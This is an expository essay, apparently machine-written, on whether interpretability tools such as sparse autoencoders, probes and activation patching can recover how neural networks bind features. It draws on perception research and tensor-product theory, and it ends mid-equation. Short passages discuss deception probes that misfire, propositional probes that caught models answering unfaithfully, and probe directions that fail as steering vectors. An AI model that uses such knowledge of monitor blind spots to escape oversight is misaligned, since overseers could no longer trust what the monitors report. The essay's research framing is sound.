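# Can interpretability methods recover how neural networks bind features into composite objects?

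## What binding is and what interpretability methods look for

Binding is the representation of which features belong together, beyond which features are present. For example, a picture of a red square beside a blue circle and a picture of a blue square beside a red circle both contain the features red, blue, square and circle, so a list of features cannot distinguish them. Two inputs with the same features in different pairings form a swap pair. A system that represents only the list may assign a feature of one object to the other, an error called misbinding or, in human perception, an illusory conjunction.

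*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt's work on early neural networks in 1961. In the paper's example, colour and shape features that describe a single apple well become ambiguous when a pear is added, because the same active features fit both a red apple with a green pear and a green apple with a red pear. Psychologists and neuroscientists ask how brains avoid this confusion. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks represent and how they compute their outputs, also ask whether the available tools can find the pairings if a network does keep track of them.

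Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the distinction exact. Their feature code $F$ has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is somewhere in the scene and 0 if not. Their object code $O$ has one entry per possible object. With two colours and two shapes there are four possible objects, and if the order is red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, then the swap pair has object codes (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0). The feature code is (1,1,1,1) for both. Anyone who knows $O$ can work out $F$, but not the other way round: seven different sets of these objects give the same all-ones feature code. For a representation $Z$, the binding information that goes beyond the features is

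$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z),$$

where $I(A;B)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. If the two pictures of the swap pair are the only possible inputs and equally likely, the feature code never varies and carries no bits, while the object code carries exactly one. Binding, in this small world, is that one bit. The definition leaves open how a network might store it.

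### Conjunctions, parts and roles

Colour and shape are the textbook case of binding, but listing the elements of other kinds of content also fails to specify how they are arranged. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* follows a review by Jerome Feldman in distinguishing the binding of visual features from the binding of words into a sentence structure. Parts and wholes are a third case, and each of the three places different demands on a code.

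Conjunctive content joins properties of one thing, as in "red square". The order of the properties does not matter, because a red square is the same thing as a square that is red. A conjunctive representation is a code for the combination, different from the codes for "red" and for "square".

Part-whole content assigns pieces to the object they make up. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* gives the example of seeing the letters T and L together, where the visual system has to represent which horizontal and vertical bars belong to which letter. A list does even worse here, since it records that vertical bars are present but not that there are two of them. Part-whole content also nests, since a bar belongs to a letter and the letter may belong to a word.

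Role-bound content assigns a filler to a structural position. In "the chef thanked the waiter", "chef" fills the role of subject and "waiter" the role of object. "The waiter thanked the chef" swaps the fillers and keeps the roles. A network has to distinguish who thanked whom, but its representation of the chef also has to stay recognisably the same in either position, or what it has learned about chefs will not carry over from one sentence to the other.

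### Where a network holds its information

As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers treat the activations at a given place in the network as a vector, a point or direction in a space with one dimension per number. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token that it updates from layer to layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, and it often adds a "summary token" for the whole image.

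Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding $h_0$, a learned vector for the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. After layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $a_k$ comes from the attention heads of layer $k$ and $m_k$ from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions: they read from the stream of one token and write to the stream of another.

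In the phrase "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" initially contains no information about colour, and only attention can bring "red" there. A trained model might combine "red" and "square" in one vector, or it might leave them in separate vectors and mark them as a pair. In an image, location can help show which features belong together. If one patch's vector contains red and square while another's contains blue and circle, the pairing can be recovered from the set of patches, even though each vector only lists features. Location doesn't help in the summary token, because its single vector has to describe both objects.

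### The methods and their assumptions

Many of the tools rest on a guess about what these vectors look like. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength, which one can estimate by projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ as long as the directions are close to perpendicular. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts take this form, from a weak one, in which some do. It finds good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. Addition ignores order, which makes binding difficult. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a "duck"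 vector plus a "capybara" vector gives the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. Likewise, red + square + blue + circle is the same vector for both members of the swap pair. A network with linear features may still be able to bind, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what each direction stands for. One direction might stand for "red square", or the network might use a different "red" direction for each object.

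A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions without labels. It is a small network in two halves, which researchers train on the activations of the larger one. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

The function $\sigma$ is typically one that sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$; together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

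$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the summed size of the entries of $z$, with $\lambda$ setting its weight; it pushes most entries to zero. As Barez and colleagues explain, a penalty on the number of active entries would be more direct, but its slope is zero almost everywhere and so gives training nothing to follow. Designers also usually fix the length of the dictionary's directions, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its entries and stretch its directions to match, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries.

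Researchers then interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The loss has no term that rewards capturing relations. A dictionary could contain separate latents for red and square, or a single latent for red squares, but it would have to be enormous to include one for every combination. A standard SAE also takes the activation at only one position at a time, so no single input contains a pairing spread over two tokens.

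A probe starts from the opposite end, with a property that the researcher has already chosen. It is a small classifier, in the linear case

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

with $g$ converting scores into a prediction, and researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on activations with known labels. For binding, the choice of label decides what the result is worth. A probe for "red is present" can be right about both members of a swap pair and reveal nothing about pairing; a probe for "the square is red" has to tell them apart. If the two activations were identical, no probe could do so, however powerful. But a powerful probe can do some of the joining itself. Suppose the activation holds "red on the left" and "square on the left" as separate features. A probe with hidden layers can combine them into "red square", and its success then shows that the pairing is computable from the activation, which is weaker than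 showing that the network has computed it. One partial safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher gives the probe random labels and checks how much it can learn anyway.

Activation patching intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores some of its activations, runs it on a second input, and puts the stored activations in place of the new ones at a chosen site $S$. The effect is

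$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ the stored activation and $M$ a score for the output, such as the model's preference for "red" over "blue" when asked about the square. Swap pairs suit this method well. Both inputs contain the same four features, so if the patch turns the answer from red to blue, a difference in which features are present cannot be the reason (though a difference in where they stand might be). A null result is harder to read, because the model may carry the same information along a second route.

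Identifying a circuit is a larger claim, because it explains how a computation runs from start to finish. A circuit is a subgraph of the model. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, MLPs or individual features, and its edges are the connections that pass information between them. Elhage and colleagues described a well-known example in a two-layer model without MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C also records "preceded by B". At the final B, a second head attends to the position with that record and copies the C from it. The record is a small piece of role-bound content, with "previous token" as the role and B as the filler. To test a circuit, researchers remove it and see whether the behaviour breaks, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives.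 Barez and colleagues observe that small circuits rarely pass both tests, and that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

### Four questions for any method

"Recovering" a binding can mean several things, and a method may manage one of them without the rest. Four questions keep them apart.

1. Is the binding information present in the activations? This is a low bar, since the raw pixels of an image would clear it. A probe can establish presence but not absence. Huang and colleagues prove that a probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, never falls below the true remaining uncertainty about the objects, so a weak probe makes the information look smaller than it is.
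2. Does the method show it? An activation may differ between the two members of a swap pair while an SAE's latents come out the same for both, with the difference lost in the reconstruction error. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for structure that a network holds in a form which the usual search for features would miss.
3. Does the method break the binding into reusable pieces that cover unseen combinations? A latent that responds only to red squares does separate the swap pair, but it is no help with the first green square. The natural test is to hold some combinations back while fitting the method and then see whether the pieces learned from the others still describe them.
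4. Does the model use what the method found? Information can sit in an activation that no later layer reads. Deciding this takes an intervention, such as a patch that changes the pairing and leaves the features alone.

The answers matter in practice because developers hope to use such tools to monitor AI systems. If a monitor detects that the features "deceive" and "user" are active inside an assistant, the assistant may be deceiving the user, but it may equally be helping a user who wants to deceive somebody else or one who has just been defrauded. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that linear probes for deception raise false alarms on honest responses and pick up spurious correlations. They attribute these failures to the many forms deception takes, not to binding, so their result shows that such monitors mislead, but not that lost pairings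 are the cause.

A more direct case is *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which aims to decode whole propositions from a model's activations. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", these are WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The method detects names and occupations separately, then combines them using a measure of which activations belong together. In tests where models answered unfaithfully to the text, in some cases because of gender bias, the decoded propositions stayed closer to the text than the models' answers did. Without binding, a monitor could not have caught a model that answered that Laura is the nurse, because it would have detected Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist either way.

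## What experiments on human perception and the brain show about binding

Psychologists first studied binding through response times and errors, and later through brain damage and recordings of single neurons. Much of this work tests feature integration theory. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposes that the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, across the whole scene at once, but reliably joins them into objects only where a person focuses attention. If so, detecting features and binding them are separate steps, and binding can fail even when detection succeeds.

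### Search times and illusory conjunctions

In the first experiment of the 1980 paper, six people looked for a target among coloured letters on a card that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 items. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was a green T. Its colour matched half of the other letters and its shape matched the rest, so people had to check which colour went with which shape. In the other condition, the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it.

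Each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for a green T when the card contained one, and 67.1 milliseconds when it didn't. Someone who checks letters one at a time and stops at the target will on average check about half of them, so the first figure should be about half the second. The ratio was 0.43. In the search for a blue letter or an S, each additional letter added only 3.1 milliseconds when the target was there. The difference between the two searches also disappeared when the card held a single letter, which fits the theory, since there were no other letters to confuse it with.

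Treisman and Gelade also considered whether the green T was just a harder target. They had people search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones, which took up to three seconds. Unlike search times for the green T, these times did not rise in a straight line with the number of items, so difficulty alone could not explain the straight-line rise for the green T. Even after 1,664 trials with the same green T, two people showed no sign of having acquired a detector for it.

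These slopes are weaker evidence that people bind one item at a time. Pashler (1987) found that extra copies of the target sped up responses, and proposed that people search large clumps of items one after another, checking all the items within a clump at once. If so, people can check several conjunctions together, and the only part of the original claim that remains is that finding a conjunction is harder than finding a feature.

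Errors are more direct evidence. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, argued that people who cannot attend to each object in turn sometimes see features in the wrong combination. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, gives the results of one of their experiments. People briefly saw three coloured letters between two black digits, reported the digits, and then said whether a particular letter, such as a red N, had been present. Some displays without a red N contained a green N and a red X, so swapping their colours would produce the target. Others contained a green N and a brown X, with no red anywhere. People wrongly reported the target on 35 per cent of trials with the first kind of display and 22 per cent with the second. (They detected real targets 68 per cent of the time.) The 22 per cent reflects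 guessing and misperceived colours, so only the extra 13 percentage points are evidence of misbinding.

People also wrongly combine parts of shapes. Prinzmetal showed twelve people two strings of circles, some of which had a short line inside, and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, people reported a plus that wasn't there on 18.5 per cent of trials, against 6 per cent when both lines had the same orientation. They made this mistake more often when the two lines were in the same string (22 per cent) than in different strings (15 per cent), even though the lines were equally far apart in both cases. Which parts people join therefore depends partly on how they group the scene, and not only on where the parts are.

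Critics have questioned whether inattention causes these errors. Treisman and Schmidt found that the errors disappeared once people no longer had to report the digits. But Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the two conditions also differed in exposure time, how soon people reported the letters, and whether they knew where to look. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, attribute most published cases to crowding, the interference between objects close together away from the centre of gaze. Crowding produces such errors even with long exposures and no second task.

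Crowding cannot explain errors between widely separated letters, which Henderson and McClelland reproduced. To allow for guessing, they compared how often people named the other letter's colour with how often they named an absent one. With four possible colours and two on the screen, someone guessing should name the other letter's colour half as often as one of the two absent colours, so only errors above that rate counted as misbinding. This excess depended on whether the target letter stood just inside one of the digits. It hardly depended on whether the other letter lay between the digits, although feature integration theory predicts that only features inside the attended region should mix. So people do misbind features of distant objects, but the theory's explanation needs revision.

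The correction for guessing carries over directly to artificial networks, where a wrong answer about a colour is also not yet a binding error.

### A patient who lost binding and kept features

In 1995, Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described a much more severe failure. Their patient, R.M., had suffered two strokes that damaged the parietal and occipital regions on both sides of his brain. When the researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he might report a yellow X. Healthy people make such errors when the display is brief. But according to *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem* (Reynolds and Desimone, 1999), R.M. often made them after looking for up to ten seconds. In UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, Robertson recalled R.M. saying things like "the color is floating off to one side".

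His perception of individual features was relatively intact. According to the review *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, he could still search for a single feature to some degree but found it very difficult to search for a conjunction of features, and he could not say where objects were even while staring at them. Feature integration theory predicts this pattern if location holds an object's features together. However, he is only one patient, and his brain damage was extensive. He was usually aware of only one object at a time, so we cannot tell from his case whether he had lost a map of locations or the ability to direct attention around it.

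A lesion resembles an intervention that removes part of a network, because in both cases one can see which abilities are lost with the missing part. R.M.'s case shows that a person can lose the ability to pair colours with shapes yet keep most of the ability to recognise them. An interpretability method that finds a clean direction for every colour and every shape therefore does not show that the network binds them, because it might find the same directions in a network that cannot bind them.

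### Cells tuned to combinations

The simplest proposal for how neurons represent a pairing of features is that each combination has its own cell. Such cells exist, and *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to red vertical lines, so its firing signals that red and vertical belong together. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten values on each of ten dimensions make 100 features but ten billion possible objects. Cells for familiar categories help only in part, because a cell that responds to zebras in general does not signal which visible contours belong to the zebra.

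Roelfsema concludes that the brain uses fixed combinations where it can and a flexible process for the rest. If artificial networks do the same, a dictionary of latents might capture the fixed combinations but miss the flexible process.

### Location and attention

In early visual areas each neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, its receptive field, and features in the same patch usually belong to the same object. Later areas have much larger receptive fields. Reynolds and Desimone point out that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, can respond to stimuli anywhere in the central visual field. This helps an animal recognise an object wherever it appears, but when a neuron for "vertical" and a neuron for "dark" both fire, their activity may not show whether the same bar is both vertical and dark.

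Their answer is that attention temporarily removes the other objects. When two stimuli A and B fall in the receptive field of one neuron, its response to the pair is roughly a weighted average of its responses to each alone:

$$r_{AB} = w\,r_A + (1-w)\,r_B.$$

Reynolds and Desimone report that in recordings from monkeys, attention to A moved the response almost exactly to $r_A$, as though $w$ were 1 and B were no longer on the screen. If the monkey attends to a dark vertical bar, the "dark" neuron and the "vertical" neuron both respond to that bar, so their activity belongs together. The same neuron's firing can therefore describe different objects at different moments. A catalogue that lists the neuron as "prefers vertical" is correct, but it omits which object the neuron is responding to at a given moment, and that information is needed to read the binding.

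Roelfsema defends a related mechanism, in which neurons that respond to features of the same object raise their firing rates together, and the increase spreads through the object's representation until it reaches every part. Response strength would then indicate which features belong together, so an analysis that records only which features are active, not how strongly, would lose this information.

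### Synchronous firing

Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that neurons might mark an object by the timing of their spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to communicate. A neuron's firing rate would indicate how well a stimulus matches its preferred feature, and neurons that fire within a few milliseconds of each other would represent features of the same object. Wolf Singer's group and others developed this into a theory of visual binding. Such a scheme could address the shortage of cells, because a neuron can join one group now and another a moment later, and several groups can exist at once.

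The idea is worth spelling out because it shows how completely a binding code can escape a feature-by-feature search. Let $s_i(t)$ be 1 if neuron $i$ fires in a short interval at time $t$ and 0 if not, and let a bar denote the average over time. The tendency of two neurons to fire together, beyond what their rates predict, is

$$C_{ij} = \overline{s_i s_j} - \bar{s}_i\,\bar{s}_j.$$

For a red square beside a blue circle, $C$ would be positive between the red and square neurons and between the blue and circle neurons. For the other member of the swap pair, a red circle beside a blue square, it would be positive between red and circle and between blue and square. Each neuron's average rate could be the same in both cases, so examining the neurons one at a time would reveal which features were present but not how they were bound.

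Early recordings gave some support to the idea that the brain binds features through synchronised firing. Roelfsema describes a study of cats by Gray and colleagues in which neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive visual input, synchronised more strongly for one long bar than for two shorter ones. But Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, raised several objections of principle.

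They first argued that the theory describes how the brain might signal a binding but not how the brain determines which features to bind, which is the hard part. The theory also needs neurons that read the signal. If these neurons respond to coincident firing in a particular group of cells, they are themselves cells for combinations, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Shadlen and Movshon's quantitative objection is that spikes often coincide by chance. If a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, the probability that three other spikes follow a given input spike within five milliseconds is 0.014. Such coincidences of four occur about once a second, which is rare enough that they could carry a message. But they estimate that a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it sends. Practically every spike then coincides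 with others within any window of five to ten milliseconds, so the receiving neuron cannot distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones.

*Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999) still defended synchrony, arguing that it may be one of several necessary conditions for awareness. Most later recordings are evidence against synchrony as a general mechanism of binding. In one experiment that Roelfsema reports, monkeys traced one curve with their attention while ignoring another. Synchrony in the primary visual cortex was about as strong between neurons responding to different curves as between neurons responding to the same curve, and one monkey showed none. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports that spike synchrony in area MT, a region that responds to motion, depended little on whether features formed a group. Slower electrical signals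 from the same area did depend on grouping, but the effect was small compared with the variation between recording sites.

Roelfsema, who argues for a rival theory, concludes that synchrony has nothing to do with binding. This goes further than the experiments support, since they cover only a few brain areas and tasks. A system could still encode information in the relations between its units, whether or not brains do.

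### Who did what to whom

Shared location cannot solve the binding problem in sentences, because the same noun can name either the one who acts or the one acted on. In *An Architecture for Encoding Sentence Meaning in Left Mid-Superior Temporal Cortex*, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) studied this problem with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. They trained classifiers on patterns of activity recorded while people read sentences. In their first experiment, patterns in a region of the left temporal lobe distinguished sentences that used the same words with the roles exchanged, such as one about a grandfather kicking a baby and one about a baby kicking a grandfather. The patterns also predicted how the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded to such differences.

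In the second experiment, activity in one part of the region carried information about the agent, who performed the action, and activity in a neighbouring part carried information about the patient, to whom it was done. Frankland and Greene compare the two parts to registers in a computer, each holding the current value of one variable. Using a register for each role is a simple way to bind fillers to roles, and tensor products generalise it.

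The pattern predicts amygdala responses, which suggests that other parts of the brain use the information. But this is a correlation, and nobody altered the pattern to see whether the emotional response would change too. Each measurement also pools the activity of many neurons. Still, the result undermines the assumption, easy to make when fitting a probe, that a content has only one code. If "dog" as agent and "dog" as patient produce different patterns, a probe trained only on agents may miss the dog when it is the patient. A probe trained on both may learn to detect the dog and ignore its role.

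### Reusable features and limited capacity

Frankland, Taylor Webb, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Cohen (2021) argue in *No Coincidence, George* that the brain can confuse features because it uses codes that help it generalise. When similar things have similar codes, whatever one learns about one of them carries over to the others, but the codes interfere when several are active at once. A separate code for each object would prevent this confusion, but learning would no longer carry over in this way.

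Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Bound by semanticity*. In their simplest model, two items are similar if they lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and unrelated otherwise. Let $b$ be the probability that a randomly chosen item lies within $\varepsilon$ of a given one, and assume $b$ is the same everywhere.

In the identification task, the model holds two items and then receives a copy of one of them, which it has to match. If the other item is farther away than $\varepsilon$, the match is certain. If it is within $\varepsilon$, which happens with probability $b$, both look equally good and the model guesses. The probability of success is therefore

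$$p_I = (1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}b = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}b.$$

In the similarity task, the model receives a new item and has to choose whichever of the two stored items is closer. It succeeds for certain when exactly one of them lies within $\varepsilon$, which has probability $2b(1-b)$, and otherwise it guesses:

$$p_S = 2b(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - 2b(1-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + b - b^2.$$

With $b$ near 0 the model identifies perfectly and judges similarity at chance. Similarity judgements are best at $b = 1/2$, where both probabilities equal 3/4. For $n$ stored items, identification becomes

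$$p_I^{(n)} = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb},$$

which for large $n$ is close to $1/(nb)$. At $b = 1/2$ it falls from 75 per cent with two items to 47 per cent with four and 25 per cent with eight.

Nurisso and colleagues found the trade-off in trained networks too. They trained an image classifier both to recognise bird species and to judge which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. Giving more weight to the evolutionary judgements improved them but made recognition worse.

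The result depends on the model's limited resolution. If similarity fell off exponentially with distance and the model could compare even the faintest similarities exactly, a steeper falloff would improve performance on both tasks, which could approach perfection. The model also treats every item as a single point without parts, roles or separate features, as the paper acknowledges. It therefore supports the account of Frankland and his co-authors only by explaining why items become hard to tell apart when many are active, and misbinding does not follow from it.

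The trade-off suggests that a network may contain both conjunctive codes and reusable features, in proportions that depend on its training. A network trained repeatedly on a small set of objects would benefit little from overlapping codes for them.

### Is the binding problem real?

Some vision scientists think the binding problem rests on a mistake. Vincent Di Lollo (2012), in *The Feature-Binding Problem Is an Ill-Posed Problem*, argued that it arose from picturing the visual cortex as a set of modules, one for colour, one for motion and so on, whose outputs would have to be combined. Many neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once, and if the brain never separates an object's features, it does not need to recombine them. Steven Scholte and Edward de Haan (2025) take a similar view in *Beyond Binding*, drawing partly on deep neural networks. They propose that the visual cortex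 represents patterns of information that naturally occur together, and that the binding problem may be an artefact of theory.

Shadlen and Movshon expect the problem of joining colour and orientation at one place to have a fairly simple solution, since early visual areas already keep features in a map of the scene. They think it is much harder to decide which contours across a scene, some of them hidden behind other objects, belong together.

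One reply is that mixed tuning reduces the binding problem without removing it. Neurons that respond to both colour and shape still cannot cover every combination, and people can pick out an unfamiliar shape that no neuron was already tuned to. Reynolds and Desimone would add that large receptive fields create ambiguity however the features are divided among neurons. The sceptics can attribute many illusory conjunctions to crowding, as Henderson and McClelland do, though R.M.'s errors and those between distant letters are harder to explain this way.

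Sceptics have a good case against asking how a brain reunites "red" and "square", because the question assumes that the brain had separated them. Their case is weaker against asking whether the brain's state differs between the two members of a swap pair, which assumes nothing about the code. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which may split a network's single code for red squares into one latent for red and another for square. A researcher may then look for the mechanism that joins the two features, although the network never separated them.

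### Where the comparison with transformers fails

Several of the constraints on the brain are absent from transformers or take a different form. A vision transformer keeps a separate vector for each patch, so it can recognise objects without losing information about location, though its summary token is more like a neuron with a large receptive field. Attention heads also have little in common with the focused attention of feature integration theory, because they operate at all positions at once and are not restricted to one object at a time.

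Human misbinding often depends on a short exposure or a competing task. A transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, so if it misbinds, the cause must be something else, such as the number of objects or how similar they are. A standard transformer also has no spikes that could coincide. Its nearest equivalent to synchrony is the match between two vectors at different positions, which an attention head computes. Like synchrony, this match is a property of the pair rather than of either vector.

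The separate regions for agent and patient also have no obvious counterpart in a transformer, which applies the same weights at every position. Codes that depend on role would have to be different directions in the same space or information stored at different tokens. One can look for them by training a probe for "chef" on sentences where the chef is the subject and testing it on sentences where the chef is the object.

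## What the mathematics of binding predicts for a dictionary of features

A network could record who thanked whom by having one feature for "chef as agent" and another for "chef as patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that codes of this kind fail. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary becomes the same set, because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

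More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two beliefs, but a network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also object that if "John-agent" and "John-patient" are both indivisible features, they are no more closely related than "John-agent" and "has a handle". Yet anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and they conclude that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts, as the two sentences do. They accept that a network could be built to have such parts, but they think it would then only be implementing a conventional symbol system.

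Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that this is a claim about representations, whereas most later tests of neural networks measure behaviour. A model may handle both sentences by a shortcut, so testing the claim requires examining the model's internal representations.

An SAE is an awkward tool for studying binding because its latents are indivisible. A researcher may label a latent "red square", but the latent is one number with one direction, and the label's two words play no part in the computation. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the same warning about the labels in network diagrams. What researchers can learn from a latent depends on how the network combined its vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas review the main proposals for how networks do this and work out how each would affect a search for features. The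 algebra below is exact for idealised codes, but they call its application to trained networks conjectural.

### Sums and slots

Let $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be the directions of $m$ features, each of length 1 and nearly perpendicular to the others. A plain sum of these directions loses the pairing, and matrix binding restores it at little cost. Before adding two items $x$ and $y$, the network multiplies each by a matrix of its own:

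$$r = Ax + By.$$

The matrices act as slots. With a red square in the first slot and a blue circle in the second, $x = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$ and $y = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$. Exchanging the shapes changes $r$ by

$$(A-B)(v_{\text{circle}} - v_{\text{square}}),$$

which is zero if $A$ and $B$ are the same and large if they are unrelated. When $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, $Av_{\text{red}}$ and $Bv_{\text{red}}$ are almost perpendicular. The network can then check for red in the first slot by computing the inner product $\langle r, Av_{\text{red}} \rangle$. The price is some extra interference, since twice as many directions have to fit in the same space.

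What would a sparse dictionary make of this? Wattenberg and Viégas take activations of the form $x + Ay$, where each feature appears in $x$ with probability $1/m$ and, independently, in $y$ with the same probability. Such an activation is a sparse sum of $2m$ nearly perpendicular vectors, so a good dictionary-learning method should find all of them:

$$\{v_1, \dots, v_m, Av_1, \dots, Av_m\}.$$

Every feature appears twice, once for each slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. With $m$ features, a list with $k$ slots would produce $km$ latents. Nesting makes the duplication worse. They describe a code for trees in which a parent with children $c_1$ and $c_2$ has the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, and each child may itself be a parent. A feature two levels down is multiplied by $M_1M_1$, $M_1M_2$, $M_2M_1$ or $M_2M_2$, and at depth $d$ it has $2^d$ echoes. A network that stored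 bars within letters within words this way would have a separate latent for the same vertical bar at every place in the tree.

Echoes do contain the pairing when read together. If the first-slot latents for red and square are both active, red and square belong to the same object. But a researcher who looks at the top examples for the two "red" latents may well label both "red", which omits the slot and therefore loses the pairing.

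The matrices also offer a reply to the complaint that "John-agent" and "John-patient" are unrelated. In a matrix code, the single matrix $BA^{-1}$ turns every first-slot feature into its second-slot counterpart. The network contains this relation, but a dictionary lists the two latents as separate entries and omits the matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest searching for it. If one linear transformation paired up many apparently redundant latents, that would be strong evidence for echoes and would also simplify the dictionary.

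Transformers plausibly do something similar. An attention head multiplies what it copies by a matrix and adds the result to the vector already at the destination, much like $x + Ay$. Wattenberg and Viégas list the differences: real networks contain nonlinear steps, a single head's matrix has low rank and so loses part of its input, and nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices are nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. It is therefore reasonable to guess that trained dictionaries contain echoes, but this does not follow from the mathematics alone.

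### Vectors that predict and vectors that control

If echoes exist, a vector that predicts what a model will do may be a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + At_{i-1}.$$

Suppose $v$ is the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, toxicity in the current word lies along $v$ and toxicity in the previous word lies along $Av$. If a researcher trains a probe only on the last word of each prompt, and that word is always harmless, like "the", the probe will learn $Av$. It may predict very well whether the model is about to write something toxic.

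Now suppose that later layers set the toxicity of the next word by computing $\langle t', v \rangle + 0.2\,\langle t', Av \rangle$ (the weights are invented for illustration). Subtracting the probe's direction $Av$ lowers this score by only 0.2, while subtracting $v$ lowers it by 1. The best intervention has the form

$$\tilde{t} = t' - c_1v - c_2Av$$

with different values for $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the probe gives no hint of what they should be. One would have to find them by experiment.

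Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. Echoes could explain this, but a probe may also pick up information that correlates with the behaviour and that the model never uses. In studies of binding, echoes could lead to false negatives. If researchers remove the first-slot "red" latent and the model still answers "red", they might conclude that the model doesn't use the feature, when the model was using the echo.

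### Outer products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method gives roles vectors of their own. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, the network multiplies every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$. The result is the tensor product $f \otimes r$, which for two vectors is the same as the outer product $fr^T$, a table of numbers. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings. "The chef thanked the waiter" becomes

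$$S = f_{\text{chef}}\,r_{\text{subj}}^T + f_{\text{waiter}}\,r_{\text{obj}}^T,$$

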